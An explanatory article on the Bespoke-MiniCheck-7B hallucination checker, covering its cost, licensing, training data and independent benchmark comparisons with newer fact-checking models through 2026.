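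On a single A6000, a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, the model checks more than 500 documents a minute. The full test set takes 55 minutes, or 30 if the software saves its computation for each document and reuses it for later claims about the same text, which leaves the average score unchanged. At the rental price of $0.80 an hour assumed in the *MiniCheck* paper, the slower run costs about 73 cents. The leaderboard's maintainers put the cost of the same job at up to $100 with GPT-4. Bespoke Labs says a single check takes about 200 milliseconds on a modern graphics processor, which is fast enough to check an answer before the user sees it.

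Developers can also get the checker through other companies' tools. Guardrails AI's *Bespoke MiniCheck* (2 September 2024) is an add-on for software that inspects the output of language models. It splits an answer into sentences, sends them to Bespoke Labs' online service and accepts those that score at least 0.5. If any sentence fails, it returns an error and a version of the answer with only the supported sentences. With the context "Alex likes dogs, but not cats", for example, the sentence "Alex likes cats" fails. The add-on requires no graphics processor, but it sends the user's text to an outside company.

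The version that Ollama announced on 18 September 2024 runs on the user's own machine. It is a compressed copy of 4.7 GB, compared with about 15 GB for the original weights, and compression can reduce accuracy. At first it gave only "yes" or "no", according to the *Integrations* page of Bespoke Labs' documentation. Without a probability, a user can't average scores or choose a stricter threshold.

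The Ollama version has been downloaded many more times than the original. Its page showed 60,900 downloads in early December 2025 and 496,700 in early May 2026. Those figures are running totals, while Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, counts only recent downloads. At the end of May 2026, Hugging Face showed 10,400 for the original and 9,570 for MiniCheck-FT5. Download counts are a weak measure of use because automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly, and a few such systems could account for Ollama's eightfold rise in five months. Spring's *Class FactCheckingEvaluator*, part of the documentation for a popular set of Java programming tools, is a firmer sign of adoption because it recommends the model by name for efficient and accurate fact-checking.

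### The licence and the public data

Anyone can download the weights, but their CC BY-NC 4.0 licence allows only non-commercial use. Businesses have to ask Bespoke Labs for a separate licence. This is easy to overlook because the *MiniCheck* repository describes the model as "commercially useable" before giving an address for licensing. A company that builds the Ollama copy into a product would presumably need permission too.

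The data are only partly open. Tang's Hugging Face collection, *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact*, includes the benchmark's development and test sets, about 59,700 labelled pairs in total, and the roughly 14,000 synthetic examples used to train the 2024 paper's models. Tang last updated those examples in June 2024, two months before the 7B model came out. The collection does not include the examples that Llama-3.1-405B generated for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Other researchers can therefore test the model, but they can't retrain it or inspect the labels it was trained on.

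## 2025 and 2026: independent tests and newer checkers

Researchers outside Bespoke Labs began publishing tests of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B in January 2025. Its average score remained strong, but its scores varied widely by kind of text, and it was weakest on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. By the end of 2025, several general-purpose models and at least one newer small checker scored clearly higher.

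### Similar averages, different verdicts

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo had similar averages on LLM-AggreFact, 77.4 and 76.2, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia compared the two models' verdicts on the benchmark's development data, splitting RAGTruth into its four parts to make 14 datasets. For each dataset, they divided the number of claims that both models flagged as unsupported by the number that at least one flagged. If each model flags 60 claims and 40 are the same, for example, the overlap is 40/80, or 50%. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. Developers who study flagged claims to learn what their system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which checker they use.

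The two models also make different kinds of mistakes. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68.5% of supported claims and rejected 53.1% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53.2% of supported claims and rejected 66.8% of unsupported ones. The table shows the results these rates would give for 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported.

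| | GPT-4 Turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged (of 100) | 53 | 67 |
| Supported claims flagged (of 900) | 284 | 421 |
| Total flagged | 337 | 488 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 14% |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would catch 14 more unsupported claims but also raise 137 more false alarms. Neither result is very useful, since flagging claims at random would be right 10% of the time. But ExpertQA is an unusually hard dataset. At the rates the model achieved on LFQA, which has long answers to everyday questions, it would flag 79 claims correctly and 74 incorrectly.

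### Copied wording and long documents

Godbole and Jia also sorted the claims by how many of their adjacent word pairs appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the five checkers they studied caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document. The checkers also tended to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. If a document says that a museum reopened in May after repairs to its roof, a checker with this bias is too likely to accept "The museum reopened in June after repairs to its roof" and to reject "Work on the roof kept visitors out until May."

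The near-identical articles in the *MiniCheck* training data should have discouraged models from relying on shared words, but this result suggests they only partly did. Another cause may be that an unsupported claim that copies most of the document's wording differs from it only in some small detail, which any reader could miss.

In Godbole and Jia's test, the effect of cutting documents into 500-token pieces varied widely between datasets. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's average score fell only from 76.7 to 75.9, but on WiCE the share of supported claims it wrongly rejected rose from 16% to 36%, and its balanced accuracy fell from 85.3 to 77.3. Verdicts changed most often when a claim's wording was spread over several pieces. On AggreFact-CNN, shorter pieces raised the score by about 2 points, so developers have to test which setting suits their documents.

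### Using a checker to compare language models

Researchers often use checkers to find out which of two language models hallucinates less. Godbole and Jia tested how well checkers do this on eight datasets that contain answers from several models. They counted a disagreement when only the human labels or only the checker's verdicts showed a statistically significant difference between two models. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B disagreed with the human labels on 20% of pairs and GPT-4 Turbo on 26%. When the labels showed a significant difference, neither checker ever picked the wrong winner. GPT-4 Turbo's full rankings of the models were closer to the human rankings, with an average correlation of 0.84 against 0.67 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Each dataset has answers from only about six models, too few to settle which checker ranks them better.

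A checker's estimate of how often a model hallucinates can be far from the true rate. Changing the checker's threshold was the most effective remedy. Godbole and Jia used labelled answers from one language model to choose the threshold at which Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimated hallucination rate matched the true one, then applied that threshold to answers from five other models. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, for the four parts of RAGTruth.

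| Task | Standard threshold | Tuned to match the hallucination rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions written from structured data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse, probably because unsupported claims are rare in RAGTruth and catching a few more of them can raise balanced accuracy even if the checker also flags many supported claims. The best threshold therefore depends on whether the user wants to catch individual errors or measure how common they are.

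### Errors in the labels

Godbole and Jia took the human labels as correct. In June 2025, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested that assumption. They sampled claims from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and from three others. A language model first discarded statements that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't reveal what "this" is. The researchers then searched the remaining 1,749 examples for bad labels:

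1. Four large models judged every example and explained their verdicts.
2. When a verdict contradicted the human label, another language model checked whether the explanation was complete, coherent and faithful to the document.
3. When an explanation passed all three checks, two of the researchers read the example themselves.

Of the 344 examples they read this way, 117 had the wrong original label, 159 were ambiguous, and only 68 were clear mistakes by the large models. One ambiguous case depended on whether the reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

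The wrong and ambiguous labels make up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the whole benchmark, because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample and did not read every example in it.

They corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and compared nine models again. The table gives the macro F1 scores of the top six after the corrections.

| Model | Before | After |
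|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 81.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth. It is now clearly behind o1 but only half a point behind fourth place. The method may also favour general-purpose models. The researchers looked for errors only where such a model's verdict differed from the label, so every correction moved the label towards that verdict. They left the four models that helped find the errors out of the ranking, but the other general-purpose models may give similar verdicts.

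People also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled 750 summaries, mostly ones on which popular checkers had disagreed. Before discussing their answers, the annotators sometimes agreed no more than chance would predict. The best checking method, which had GPT-4o check each summary in parts, reached a balanced accuracy of only 62.3%. MiniCheck-FT5 scored 50.1%, about the same as random guessing. Bao and colleagues did not test Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and they gave the MiniCheck models whole summaries instead of the single sentences those models are meant to check. The results show that small checkers can fail on hard cases, but give little indication of how often they fail in ordinary use.

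### Claims that take several steps to check

Seo and colleagues also tested the general-purpose models with nine worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), which helped nearly all of them. The best, o1, reached a macro F1 of 88.7, 7.5 points higher than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

The gap was largest on CoverBench and Hover, two of the datasets from outside LLM-AggreFact. CoverBench's claims are about complicated material such as financial tables, and Hover's combine facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. On claims from LLM-AggreFact itself, o1 led by only 3.4 points.

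| Model | CoverBench | Hover | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with worked examples | 75.1 | 85.3 | 88.7 |
| ClearCheck | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 59.3 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on ANLI only | 58.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 |

The paper's appendix gives somewhat different scores for the individual datasets, including 78.5 for o1 and 60.0 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on CoverBench, but the gap between the two models is large in both sets of scores.

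To try to close this gap, the researchers built ClearCheck by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, on 57,000 examples from ANLI and 25,200 new ones that require several steps of reasoning. To make a new example, a language model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs." It asks a question about that fact ("What is a computer program?") and finds the answer in another article. After several rounds, it combines the facts into a claim that a reader can verify only by connecting the articles. To make an unsupported version, the researchers remove some of the articles or change a detail in the claim.

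The new examples raised the small model's score from 81.1 to 83.8, with most of the gain on CoverBench and Hover. But the gain also depended on training the model, by copying a larger one, both to give a verdict directly and to write out its reasoning first. When the researchers trained it on direct verdicts only, it scored 80.9. The finished ClearCheck scores the same whether or not it writes out its reasoning, so users can skip the reasoning and get a verdict sooner.

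Seo and colleagues also used their method to train InternLM2.5-7B, the base model of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Their version scored 82.8, compared with 81.2 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. A training method they had described in detail thus did slightly better than the company's private selection of data on the same base model.

### Checkers that explain their verdicts

Like MiniCheck-FT5, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B doesn't explain its verdicts. In December 2025, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, described a checker with 8 billion parameters that also writes an explanation. They started with the 52,000 public examples that Lei and colleagues had used to train FactCG. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for these examples. The researchers kept an example only if it passed three tests:

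- The verdict matched the existing label.
- The explanation made the small model more confident of the right answer.
- Showing the example to the small model helped it with at least half of a varied set of other cases.

They trained the small model on the examples that passed, then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a higher reward:

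reward = correct verdict + useful explanation + correct format

Each part is worth 1 or 0. To test whether an explanation is useful, the researchers give it to an untrained Llama 3.1 8B along with the document and the claim. The explanation earns its point if that model then reaches the right verdict. This method scores free text automatically, but an explanation that merely asserts the right verdict might also earn the point.

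The full method produced a macro F1 of 86.4, compared with 79.1 when the researchers trained the same base model on the 52,000 labels alone. Removing only the reward for useful explanations lowered the score to 85.7, so that reward improved the explanations more than the verdicts. In a comparison of 120 explanations, human judges found FaithLens more informative than GPT-4o in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%.

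Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, trained checkers to quote the evidence, suggest a correction and name the type of error, such as presenting a forecast as something that has already happened. On the researchers' own test, their better checker identified the right type far more often than any general-purpose model, but the test came from the same process as the training data. On FRANK, a set of real errors that people had labelled, it led the best general-purpose model by less than 0.1 points at telling supported from unsupported summaries. Producing the extra detail takes the checkers more than 30 seconds for each summary, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B takes about a fifth of a second to check a single claim.

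### Training for one field

Another way to improve a small checker is to train it further on the kind of text it will read. *FISCAL* (Sharma, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) did this for finance by training "MiniCheck-7B", presumably Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on about 14,300 synthetic examples built from financial documents. To make the examples, language models paraphrased claims, removed the evidence for them, or changed a figure or a year in the document.

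On FinDVer, an outside test of financial claims, the extra training raised F1 from 59.7 to 70.5. F1 combines the share of supported claims that the checker accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. The original model was mainly too strict, accepting only 46% of supported claims. The retrained model accepted 58%, which is still low.

The paraphrased claims were the most important part of the training data. When Sharma and colleagues left them out, the checker accepted only 53% of supported claims on the team's own test, down from 85%. This fits Godbole and Jia's finding that checkers tend to reject paraphrases, and suggests that training on paraphrased claims can reduce the problem.

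### How the model ranks now

Si and colleagues compared 15 models on the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and Hover, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B came seventh. They ranked the models by average macro F1, so these scores are not comparable with the model's balanced accuracy of 77.4 at release.

| Model | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 |
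| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.6 |
| o3 | 82.1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 80.7 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B still beats GPT-4o, but it is more than 5 points behind GPT-5.2. It is level with ClearCheck in this comparison, partly because CoverBench is left out. FaithLens leads GPT-5.2 by 0.3, which is too small a difference to be meaningful on a test of about 1,200 claims. Bai and colleagues report 81.4 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 85.9 for GPT-5 on six of the same datasets. These results aren't independent confirmation, because the two teams overlap and report identical scores for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on each dataset.

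Si and colleagues say they used the labels corrected by Seo and colleagues, but they may have used the old ones by mistake. Their Hover scores for o1 and GPT-4o, 79.9 and 73.6, are close to the 79.5 and 73.2 that Seo and colleagues found before the corrections, and about 5 points below the scores afterwards. If they did use the old labels, the table probably makes Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B look better than it should against most general-purpose models, since the corrections raised those models' scores more than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's.

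Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B still has a price advantage, though a smaller one than in 2024. Si and colleagues paid $15.30 to run the test with GPT-5.2 but only $1.20 with DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also more accurate than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. At the speed and rental price given for its release, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would run the same test for about 3 cents. But DeepSeek-V3.2 costs only a tenth of a cent per check, which is affordable for many uses.

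Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has probably slipped further since then, because newer general-purpose models have come out. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested some of these on a harder task in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They planted errors, such as a misreading of a tool's output, in records of AI agents at work, then asked 14 general-purpose models whether each record contained an error. GPT-5.4 did best in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in Chinese, at 64.6%. Guessing would score about 50%. The results show that even the newest models often miss errors when the evidence is spread over many steps. They don't show how Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B compares with those models, because Qiu and colleagues did not test it and the records are much longer than a typical claim and its document.
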